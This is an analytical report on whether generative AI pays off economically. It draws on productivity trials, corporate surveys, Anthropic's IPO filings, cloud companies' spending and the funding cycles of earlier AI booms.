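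Researchers can't tell from sales of a free product the most that people would pay for it, so they offer people choices between the product and money. Using this method, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that Americans would need to be paid an average of $98 to go without generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) for a month. Multiplied by 82 million users and twelve months, that comes to about $97 billion a year, many times what US consumers then paid for these products.

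The estimate is generous in one respect, because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Collis and Felix Eggers used a similar method and valued search engines at about $17,500 a year for a typical user, which few people could pay.

The question also covered all generative AI together. Someone might want $98 to give up every chatbot for a month but only $2 to give up ChatGPT alone if Google's Gemini remained free. Competition can therefore leave customers with a great deal of value and companies with little. High consumer surplus is good evidence that people get something from AI, but it isn't a reason for investors to expect a profit.

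### What controlled trials have found

A controlled trial can measure value more directly by giving AI to some people or tasks at random and comparing the results. The best-known is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks in large projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

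In one study, programmers' tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Their mistake is a reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own gains, including McKinsey's, where 80% of those who use AI at work say it has made them more productive.

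The result applies to experienced people working on familiar code with models that are now far behind the best. The trial may also have missed some of the tools' benefit. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant recalls holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid doing them without AI. The participant also found later models, such as Claude Opus 4, far more capable.

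METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks. The paper names tools such as Claude Code and Codex but not the models they ran. AI cut the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers (range 38% faster to 9% slower) and 4% for the new ones (range 15% faster to 9% slower). Both margins of error include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

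METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts six of them to nine hours and the other four to two hours, so it saves 38% of the time overall. If she withholds the four tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial will show a saving of 10%.

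Other programmers turned down METR's offer of $50 an hour to work on projects of their own choosing. They gave up money to keep using AI, which suggests that they value it, although the lower pay may also have put people off. METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial. A programmer may also value a tool because it makes work more pleasant, even if it doesn't help them produce more.

#### From more code to more software

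Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, between 2022 and 2026. They matched each programmer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The study did not assign tools at random. The table shows programmers' output after they adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been.

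| Stage of the work | Multiple |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Programmers produced seventeen times as much code but only 30% more finished software. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. Elasticity measures how easily more of one thing makes up for a shortage of another, and 0.25 means not easily. If code and human effort matter equally at one stage, and each starts at 1, the relation is:

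output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

In this model, if human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Better code generators would therefore add little until AI can also take over the reviewing or people spend more time on it.

The study may still overstate the tools' effect, because people often adopt a new tool just before starting a busy project. The researchers checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. They also used internal data from Microsoft, which sells one of the AI tools they studied, but Microsoft probably would not have wanted them to find that most of the gain disappears.

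Outside GitHub, the gain seems to shrink further. The number of new apps rose clearly in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less on Google Play and hardly at all on the software site SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and more of them failed to attract even a small audience. Either the extra apps are poor or people have not found them yet. These figures leave out software that companies build for their own staff, which could account for much of the value.

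More code can also create problems that individual programmers don't see. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking programming teams. Individual output had risen by May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had risen several times faster.

#### Customer support, office work and pay

The results are more consistent in customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents as their employer gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies using a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents worked slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. Although the employer did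 not choose at random who got the tool first, resolved problems are a much closer measure of what customers want than lines of code.

In 2025, Eleanor Dillon and colleagues, some of them at Microsoft, reported on a randomised trial of Microsoft's Copilot with 7,137 office workers at 66 companies. Those who used the assistant spent about two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers could not detect any change in how many tasks people did or which ones. The workers gained time, but the trial doesn't show that their employers got more work for their money.

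Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations to official records of their earnings and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the records ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than a percent or two. The study covers the first two years after ChatGPT's release, before coding agents were common.

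AI sellers report larger time savings. Employees at companies with ChatGPT Enterprise accounts save nearly an hour a day, according to OpenAI data cited by Fortune (2026). Those companies chose to buy the product, and OpenAI chose to publish the figure, so it shows what some customers may gain rather than the typical gain.

### What companies report

The claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by MIT's NANDA project. Its researchers reviewed more than 300 public AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences. They counted a tool as successful if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

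The 95% figure includes many organisations that never ran a pilot, so it is not the failure rate of pilots. The report found that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. About a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, the report put successful use at 40% of organisations. It also found widespread use of personal chatbot accounts at work, which would not appear in a company's financial records.

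The sample is small, people at AI conferences are not typical managers, and the researchers relied on interviews instead of company accounts. NANDA also develops technology for connecting AI agents, and the report recommends such systems. The figure is therefore poor evidence that AI has no value, but it does suggest that companies found it much harder to build AI into their own processes than to give staff a chatbot.

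In McKinsey's larger survey from May and June 2026, which had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, 37% attributed some of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), which is close to operating profit, to AI. Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) had reported 39% a year earlier, so this share barely changed even though the proportion of organisations using AI on a large scale rose from 38% to 44%. Only about 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and called its effect significant.

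These are opinions about profit, some of them from employees who never see the accounts, and respondents who don't report an effect may not know of one. Companies rarely measure AI's effect on profit. Goldman Sachs analyzed results for late 2025 and found that 10% of management teams at large US companies in the S&P 500 quantified AI's effect on a particular use, and 1% quantified its effect on earnings (Fortune, 2026). *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds that the bank found gains of about 30% in two specific uses but no link between AI and productivity across the economy.

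Companies that measure their savings from AI often find they saved less than they aimed for. In a survey of 951 companies by the consultancy Bain, nearly 40% of those that had measured savings found less than 10%, after aiming for 11% to 20%. Yet 90% of the companies surveyed were raising their AI budgets (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why the AI economy is like a bad dating app*). Savings below 10% can still be worth having, so the larger budgets may be sensible. They could also reflect fear of falling behind, or the hopes of the companies' own investors.

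### Why so much use shows up as so little profit

A useful product can have an effect too small for managers to notice. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees who cost $100,000 each, and an annual profit of $20 million. If 450 of them use AI and save 3% of their time, as the Danish users reported, the time saved is worth $1.35 million a year. Subscriptions at $30 a month per user cost $162,000. The net gain of about $1.2 million is more than seven times the cost of the subscriptions but only about 6% of profit. Losing a customer or a change in the exchange rate could easily affect profit by more than that.

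The company also gets that $1.2 million only if it turns the saved time into more sales or fewer paid hours. Workers may instead keep the time for themselves, as the Copilot users who worked less in the evening did. That benefits the workers, but their employer pays for the product. If it stops paying because it sees no return, the workers may lose the benefit.

Some of the time AI saves goes into work nobody needs. The consultant Amy Webb told Fortune about a company where presentations that once took a week now take a day, and the same team receives five times as many. Demirer and colleagues' results show the same pattern in software, where people write code quickly and then wait for slower reviewers.

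Competition can pass the gains from AI on to buyers. If every accounting firm uses AI to save 10% of its costs and they all cut their prices to keep their clients, the clients benefit while the firms' profits stay the same. Surveys of profit would not show this benefit. It should eventually appear as lower prices or better service, but so far there is much less evidence of that than of time savings.

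AI companies have the most reason to favour delay as the explanation. When factories first replaced steam engines with electric motors, they gained little until they had rearranged the whole building, which took decades. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of the organisations with the largest gains had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. But McKinsey sells advice on such redesigns, and successful companies may find it easier to pay for them. If delay is the main reason, the companies that reorganised first should report higher profits over the next few years, and the 37% should start to rise.

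Some AI products may have little value. One of Webb's clients had run 14 or 15 AI pilots since the start of the year without putting any into wider use. But low value can't explain the support agents' results or the programmers who refuse $50 an hour, so it fits particular products better than AI as a whole. Small savings for many workers, much of which never shows up in company accounts, explain most of the evidence without assuming that AI is useless or that profits are about to surge.

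### Where the value is clearest

Customers benefit most clearly from AI when the work is frequent and someone can quickly check the result. Customer support meets both conditions, and so does much programming, although AI increases the amount of code written far more than the amount of software finished. Daily use of AI follows a similar pattern. Gallup found that 44% of employees in technology use it daily, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and 8% to 17% in other industries.

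Even among workers, a small group gets most of the benefit. Lazer and colleagues surveyed 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026. A third of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who said it saved them eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. People tend to overestimate such savings, as METR's first trial showed, so the totals may be too high. But if the pattern is right, the average is a poor guide to how much any one customer benefits. A company could lose most of its users after a price rise and still keep those who get most of the value.

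The evidence is weaker for general office assistants, which save time without a measured increase in output, and for the many new consumer apps that few people use. It is weakest for ChatGPT's free users, who are the great majority. Surveys suggest many would miss ChatGPT, but nobody outside the company can tell how many would subscribe if free access ended.

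## How far has spending on AI run ahead of revenue?

Even if customers value AI highly, their payments have to cover the machines it runs on, and AI companies have committed to paying for those many years ahead. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion. Its final prospectus lists about $900.9 billion in spending commitments for computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026).

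Comparing the two figures directly exaggerates the gap, because the revenue covers nine months and the payments run until 2045. It is fairer to compare revenue with the $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is slightly more than a year of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter pace, so the company has to keep growing to pay that year's computing bill with customers' money.

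### Anthropic's running costs

Anthropic had revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. In 2026 it moved in and out of operating profit:

| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January to March | $4.73 billion | $1.67 billion loss |
| April to June | $11.56 billion | $0.97 billion profit |
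| July to September | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion loss |

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing, its largest cost, in 2025, according to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. That was about $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion, according to figures in Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. That was 55 cents for every dollar of revenue. These totals cover research as well as service to customers, so the computing used to serve customers must cost well under 55 cents per dollar. On average, then, Anthropic's prices more than cover that computing. Some heavy users on flat subscriptions may still cost more than they pay, and the average would look worse if suppliers were renting out machines below cost to win Anthropic's business.

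Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss came mainly from $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' charitable donations, according to the company's amended filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The rented computing is more worrying, because Anthropic will need even more of it if customer demand again exceeds the capacity it has under long-term contracts.

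Anthropic's growth also slowed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, after rising 144% the quarter before. Cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to stronger rival models and expects growth to pick up. The run rate at the end of October was $81 billion, about a fifth above the third-quarter pace, which is consistent with that expectation.

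### How a rising valuation produces a loss

Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, 83 times its operating loss. As in the half-year accounts, most of the difference comes from convertible notes, and the loss on them builds up in steps.

Suppose a company borrows $1 billion and the lender may swap the loan for 10 million shares, worth $100 each at the time.

1. The company receives $1 billion in cash and records a debt of $1 billion.
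2. Three months later, investors value the shares at $180. The lender could now swap the loan for shares worth $1.8 billion, so the company raises the recorded debt to $1.8 billion and reports the extra $0.8 billion as a loss.
3. After another three months the shares are worth $300. The company raises the debt to $3 billion and reports a further loss of $1.2 billion.
4. The lender takes the shares. The $3 billion debt disappears, and the company never pays it in cash.

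If the shares had fallen back to $180 before the swap, the company would have reported a gain of $1.2 billion even though it was doing worse. Earlier shareholders did bear a cost, since they gave up shares worth $3 billion for $1 billion in cash, but that cost came from selling part of the company at a price that turned out to be too low.

The largest items in Anthropic's accounts compare as follows, in billions of dollars. The half-year figures come from Rijo and the third-quarter figures from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

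| | January to June | July to September | Nine months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating loss | 0.69 | 0.57 | 1.26 |
| Change in value of convertible notes and similar items | 72.39 | 21.94 | 94.32 |
| Everything else, net | 7.67 | 0.79 | 8.46 |
| Net loss | 80.75 | 23.29 | 104.04 |

The operating loss and the change in value leave $7.67 billion of the half-year loss unexplained. In the cash-flow statement, Franzen found $8.72 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments. These charges exceed the unexplained amount by about $1.05 billion, so Anthropic must also have had some income outside its operations. Interest is a likely source, because the company held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

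Anthropic's investors, by contrast, report gains. Amazon recorded a gain of $50.5 billion on its Anthropic stock in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors wrote, "The investor's gain is the issuer's charge." Neither the gain nor the charge comes from customer payments, so a reader who dismisses Anthropic's loss as an accounting effect should also discount Amazon's gain.

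### The November share sale

The $104 billion loss did not deter investors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that on 17 November the company planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised at most $64.4 billion. A day later Anthropic (2026) announced a sale of 980 million shares at $83, or $81.3 billion. The banks running the sale then took up an option on 147 million more, which brought the total to $93.5 billion.

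Anthropic itself received $91.6 billion of this, before fees. Anthropic says it also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All seven make chips or rent out computers, so more than a fifth of the $117.6 billion Anthropic raised came from companies that stand to gain when it buys more computing.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit in September. Adding the $117.6 billion brings the total to about $264 billion, nearly four times the computing payments due in the first year. Anthropic can therefore cover its computing payments for some time even if demand is lower than it expects.

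### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to about $900 billion, partly because the company kept signing contracts and partly because the totals count different things.

| Source of the total | Total | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September draft, reported by Reuters | $518 billion | Planned spending with six partners over a decade |
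| October filing, added up by The Culled Criterion | $637 billion | Contracts with seven suppliers that carry dollar figures |
| Amended filing of 2 November | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September |
| Final prospectus | $900.9 billion | Committed spending on computing and infrastructure |

Even the largest total is incomplete. EconoTimes reports that contracts without fixed dollar amounts could add another $150 billion to $175 billion.

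Anthropic can avoid only a minority of these payments. In the September draft, about 80% of the $518 billion was either non-cancelable or owed whether or not Anthropic used the machines. In the amended filing, contracts worth $213.8 billion, or 24% of the total, include termination rights or conditions that must be met before they begin. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. Anthropic can still leave its deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach.

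The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?* divides the total in a similar way. It counts $431 billion as minimum spending or rent. The other $206 billion covers payments that Anthropic owes only if the capacity arrives and amounts stated as upper limits. The outlet uses AI to help write its articles, but its figures are close to AIStockWire's.

The amended filing shows about $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the first twelve months, which leaves an average of about $116 billion a year for the rest of the period. If computing keeps taking 55% of revenue, as it did in the first half of 2026, Anthropic needs about $211 billion a year in revenue to cover those payments, or 2.6 times its October run rate. It grew by a larger multiple in the first half of 2026 alone, but it would have to reach and sustain that revenue, and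 its customers have made few spending commitments.

### How dependable Anthropic's customers are

Usage fees made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Much of this comes from customers with no long-term contract, while Anthropic's contracts can require years of payments. One equipment lease commits it to about $125.2 billion of rent over five years.

Its revenue has become less concentrated. In 2025, two customers supplied nearly a quarter of it, but in the first nine months of 2026, five customers together supplied about 25%, according to Nolan. The Culled Criterion adds that none supplied more than 10%. At the end of September, about 250 customers had each paid at least $10 million over the previous year, and more than 11,900 had each paid at least $100,000.

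Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers it had a year earlier now spend nine times as much in total. This is strong evidence that many of them find the product useful, but many others could still have left. If ten customers had each paid $1 million and nine then quit, retention would still be 900% if the tenth now paid $90 million.

Customer counts also understate Anthropic's dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose online marketplaces handle nearly half of its revenue. All three supply Anthropic's computers, own part of the company and sell competing AI. If one of them promoted its own model instead, Anthropic might lose thousands of customers at once. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules, and it ought to give up that money.

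### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI has published no prospectus, so its figures come from leaks and press reports. CNBC reported in February 2026 that the company had used about $8 billion of cash in 2025. That is much less than its operating loss of $20.92 billion, presumably because some costs, such as stock-based pay, require no cash and others fall due later.

OpenAI had revenue of about $5.7 billion and an operating margin of about −122% from January to March 2026, according to a report by The Information cited in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. That implies an operating loss of roughly $7 billion. Anthropic had slightly less revenue over the same period and lost about a quarter as much.

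OpenAI has signed computing contracts worth $730.4 billion, by AIStockWire's count, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Most of the contracts have no published cancellation terms. The total is 32 times OpenAI's annualized first-quarter revenue. AIStockWire counts $671.5 billion for Anthropic, which is 35 times its annualized first-quarter revenue but only 10 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. These ratios can shrink quickly when a company grows, and OpenAI's may have shrunk too.

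Some of the largest spending commitments have already shrunk. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026, according to CNBC, it was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of computing spending by 2030. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that OpenAI expected its first profit in 2030, after an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028. That forecast depends on very rapid growth, and by December 2026 OpenAI was reportedly behind its internal revenue targets.

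### The cloud companies

Much of the spending appears in the accounts of the companies that rent computers to the laboratories. In their results for 2025, published early in 2026, the three largest spenders to give a figure for the whole calendar year reported the following:

| | Capital spending, 2025 | Forecast for 2026 | Free cash flow, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | about $131 billion | about $200 billion | $11 billion |
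| Alphabet | $91 billion | $175–185 billion | $73 billion |
| Meta | $72 billion | $115–135 billion | $44 billion |

Microsoft, whose financial year ends in June, spent another $37.5 billion in the last three months of 2025. Some of this money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

Amazon has the least cash to spare. Its operations brought in about $139.5 billion of cash in 2025. If that grew by 20% in 2026, to about $167 billion, spending $200 billion would leave it about $33 billion short. Amazon could easily borrow that much, but its existing business would no longer be paying for all of its machines.

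Alphabet borrowed about $32 billion within a few days in February 2026, partly through a 100-year bond. Alphabet is rich enough that lenders take little risk. Oracle is in a weaker position. It spent about $13 billion more cash than it generated in the year to November 2025, and it planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion in 2026 through borrowing and share sales. It also depends heavily on OpenAI to pay for the capacity it is building.

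Companies don't count some obligations as debt until a building opens or a lease begins. The European Central Bank estimated that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of such commitments in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes. The bank argued that a promise to pay rent for fifteen years can burden a company much as a loan does. Adding this sum to the laboratories' contracts could count the same data centre twice, because a cloud company may lease it from a builder and then rent the computers inside to a laboratory.

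### How much revenue would repay the spending

Whether the spending can pay for itself depends on how long the machines last, how much of the revenue is left after running costs, and what return investors want. For an outlay that earns the same amount each year for *n* years, at a required return of *r*:

yearly cash needed = outlay × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

yearly revenue needed = yearly cash needed ÷ margin

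The margin here is the part of revenue left after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs, but before the cost of the machines. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on machines that last five years, keeps a margin of 50% and needs a return of 10%. It must collect $26.4 billion of cash a year, which takes $52.8 billion of revenue. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

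| Change | Yearly revenue needed |
| --- | --- |
| None | $52.8 billion |
| Machines last 3 years | $80.4 billion |
| Machines last 8 years | $37.5 billion |
| Margin of 30% | $87.9 billion |
| Margin of 70% | $37.7 billion |
| Required return of 5% | $46.2 billion |
| Required return of 15% | $59.7 billion |

The required return matters least, because the money comes back within a few years. The company needs $146 billion a year if all three assumptions are at their worst and $22 billion if they are at their best, so two honest analysts' estimates for the same data centre can differ by a factor of more than six.

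Companies and investors disagree most about how long chips last. In 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry has argued that two or three years is more realistic, because newer chips do the same work for less electricity, but Google has said that its own AI chips from seven or eight years ago are still fully in use. An old chip is worth running as long as customers pay more than its electricity and upkeep cost, which is likely when chips are scarce and much less likely when they are plentiful.

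Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend a combined $500 billion or so in 2026. On the middle assumptions, they would need about $264 billion of extra revenue a year for five years to repay that one year's spending. If all of that extra revenue came from AI labs that spend 55% of their revenue on computing, the labs would need $480 billion a year in revenue from their own customers. Anthropic's annualized revenue in October was $81 billion.

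That result makes the cloud companies look worse off than they are. Buildings and power lines last for decades, some of the machines do ordinary cloud work, and Meta and Alphabet can earn money from AI by selling more advertising, without anyone buying an AI product. But the calculation covers only one year of spending, and the companies will need more revenue to recover what they spend in 2027.

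Justifying share prices would take more revenue than repaying the spending. PitchBook (2026) estimates that revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with gross margins of 40% to 50%, could justify Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. The company was worth about $1.6 trillion at the closing price on 20 November. Scaling PitchBook's revenue range in proportion gives roughly $570 billion to $740 billion, at least seven times the October run rate.

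### When suppliers fund their customers

Some of the industry's revenue starts out as its suppliers' own money. For example, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in a laboratory, which then spends all of it on the maker's chips. Those chips cost $2.5 billion to produce.

The maker's accounts show $10 billion of sales and $7.5 billion of gross profit. The $10 billion investment does not count as an expense, because the maker received shares in return. Yet nobody outside the two companies has paid anything, and the maker has $2.5 billion less cash than before. If investors expected the profit to last and paid $25 for each dollar of it, the maker's market value would rise by $187.5 billion, ignoring tax and other costs.

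The outcome depends on whether the laboratory's customers pay for what the chips produce. If they do, the shares may be worth more than $10 billion, which would make them a good investment for the maker. If they don't, the maker has to write off the shares, and the $10 billion loss turns its $7.5 billion profit into a $2.5 billion loss, the amount it spent on production. It will have lost much more if chips were so scarce that another buyer would have paid $10 billion in cash for them.

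Real deals are seldom that circular. Amazon agreed in 2026 to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, which committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud service over ten years, according to InterCapital. Amazon's investment can cover at most a quarter of that spending. The commitment averages at least $10 billion a year, or about 8% of the service's 2025 revenue of $129 billion, so Amazon could be funding spending equal to about 2% of that revenue.

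Cape Fear Advisors calculate that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs went to Microsoft. That is around $17 billion, or about 6% of Microsoft's revenue in its financial year to June 2025. It is also more than the roughly $13 billion that Microsoft had agreed to invest in OpenAI since 2019, so Microsoft's own money cannot account for all of it. OpenAI's customers paid only $13.07 billion that year. The rest of what OpenAI spent had to come from investors such as the Japanese company SoftBank, and Microsoft would lose some of its revenue from OpenAI if they stopped investing.

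For Nvidia, it is only possible to estimate an upper limit on the share of revenue that its own investments in AI laboratories could fund. In September 2025 it announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. In February 2026 it agreed to invest $30 billion instead, having already promised Anthropic up to $10 billion. If the two laboratories spent the whole $40 billion on Nvidia's chips in a single year, that would equal about 19% of Nvidia's $216 billion revenue in the financial year to January 2026. The true share is probably much lower, since the laboratories will spread the money over several years and spend part of it on other things.

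Circular financing therefore appears to account for a modest part of the suppliers' current revenue, but their future revenue is more exposed to it. In January 2026, Microsoft reported $625 billion of signed contracts that it had yet to fulfil, about 45% of it from OpenAI. An investor who values Microsoft partly on those contracts is relying on OpenAI to raise or earn the money to pay for them.

### Debt and falling prices, or scarce machines

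Ed Zitron, one of the best-known critics of AI companies' finances and the writer of the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, argues that AI laboratories sell their services for less than they cost to provide, and that lenders are financing data centres whose main tenants lose money. In November 2025 he published documents showing that OpenAI had spent $8.67 billion with Microsoft in nine months on only the running of its models for users. He estimated OpenAI's revenue for those months at $4.3 billion or more, which looks low because its leaked accounts show $13.07 billion for the whole year. Even so, the documents suggest that OpenAI spent most of what users paid on serving them.

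Anthropic's accounts show that not every laboratory must work this way. Its computing costs, including those for research, fell from 251% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026.

The sceptics' argument about debt is stronger because it doesn't depend on the product losing money today. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $81 billion, its computing payments would exceed that by about $35 billion a year from late 2027, before it paid any staff. Its cash could cover the gap for several years, so shareholders would take losses long before suppliers went unpaid. Other companies have less protection. Dina reports that Broadcom has sought $60 billion of debt to fund its chips, and the September draft listed $161.2 billion of equipment leases tied to Broadcom. According to The Culled Criterion, Anthropic may also issue up to $42 billion of notes connected with that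 financing. If a laboratory stopped paying, the loss would pass to companies and lenders that may never have considered themselves AI investors.

Zitron also argued in October 2025 that OpenAI would need about $400 billion within a year to build everything it had announced. OpenAI raised far less and scaled back its plans. He was right that the company could not afford everything it had announced, but because it could reduce its plans, it did not have to go bankrupt over them.

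Those who defend the spending reply that AI laboratories have more demand than their machines can meet. According to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, Anthropic signed most of its contracts after unexpectedly high demand for its coding and office tools. The company says it has at times wanted more computing than cloud providers would sell it. In the third quarter it paid a premium for $5.0 billion of short-term capacity, which few firms would do unless they had a use for it. On this view, a long contract saves money by replacing expensive capacity that Anthropic would otherwise have to rent. A laboratory with spare machines could also use them for research, or perhaps sell the time to a rival.

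This defence is convincing for 2026, but the contracts may last much longer than the shortage. Every large cloud company is building at once, and buyers who fear a shortage tend to order more than they need. The price of short-term computing should give an early warning. While it stays above the price in long contracts, as it did in autumn 2026, those contracts are worth having. If it falls below, Anthropic and OpenAI will be paying more for their machines than competitors that waited, and will find it harder to match those competitors' prices.

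## Do investors set off AI booms, and are they mistaken when they do?

Multi-year computing contracts make sense only if demand for AI lasts about as long as the contracts do. According to the cycle claim, that demand comes partly from investors' hopes and will fade with them. Investors start a boom if it would not have begun without their money, and amplify it if it would have begun anyway but stayed smaller or ended sooner. The evidence that they amplify booms is much stronger than the evidence that they start them.

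At least six other things could start a boom, and each implies a different order of events.

| Possible starter | What should come first |
| --- | --- |
| Technical advance | A system does something new, and money follows within months |
| Public use | Many people use a product before most investors pay for it |
| Researchers' promises | Scientists forecast breakthroughs, and funders pay before there is a product |
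| The press | Coverage grows before use or investment does |
| Governments | State programmes come before private money |
| Managers' fear of falling behind | One company moves, and rivals copy it before they know whether AI pays |
| Investors | Funding and share prices rise before anything new works or sells |

The order of events is imperfect evidence of cause, since investors may buy shares in March because they expect a good product in June. But money invested after a boom has begun can't have started it.

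### Who paid, and who stopped paying

Shareholders had almost no part in the early boom and bust in machine translation. In 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. Newspapers reported it excitedly, and US government agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation over the following decade. In 1966 a committee advising those agencies, known as ALPAC, concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The agencies then cut most of the funding.

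The downturn of the 1970s was similar. Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI. In 1973 he reported that the field had fallen far short of its promises. Programs that solved toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. The council withdrew most of its support, and AI research survived at only a few British universities.

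The main funder in the United States was the Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA. A 1969 law had barred the department from funding research without a direct military use, so AI would have lost some of its funding even if it had done well. DARPA also declined to continue a five-year speech recognition programme after it ended in 1976, although one of the programme's systems, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy, had met the target of recognising about a thousand words.

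Private money mattered more in the 1980s. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, said it saved tens of millions of dollars a year by using a program called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed. XCON was an expert system, meaning that it applied rules collected from human specialists. Other companies wanted the same savings, and by a common estimate they were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI by 1985, mostly on in-house departments. Japan's government announced a large programme to build intelligent computers, and the American and British governments responded with their own.

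Venture funds also backed AI companies, and several of these companies, including Symbolics, sold shares to the public. But they depended on corporate customers and military contracts, and business from both shrank from about 1987. Ordinary workstations could run the same software for less than specialised machines. Expert systems were expensive to keep up to date, since each change in the business could require new rules. A new head of computing research at DARPA cut AI funding sharply. The stock market crash of October 1987 makes it harder to establish what caused what, but a general crash doesn't explain why customers abandoned specialised machines for workstations.

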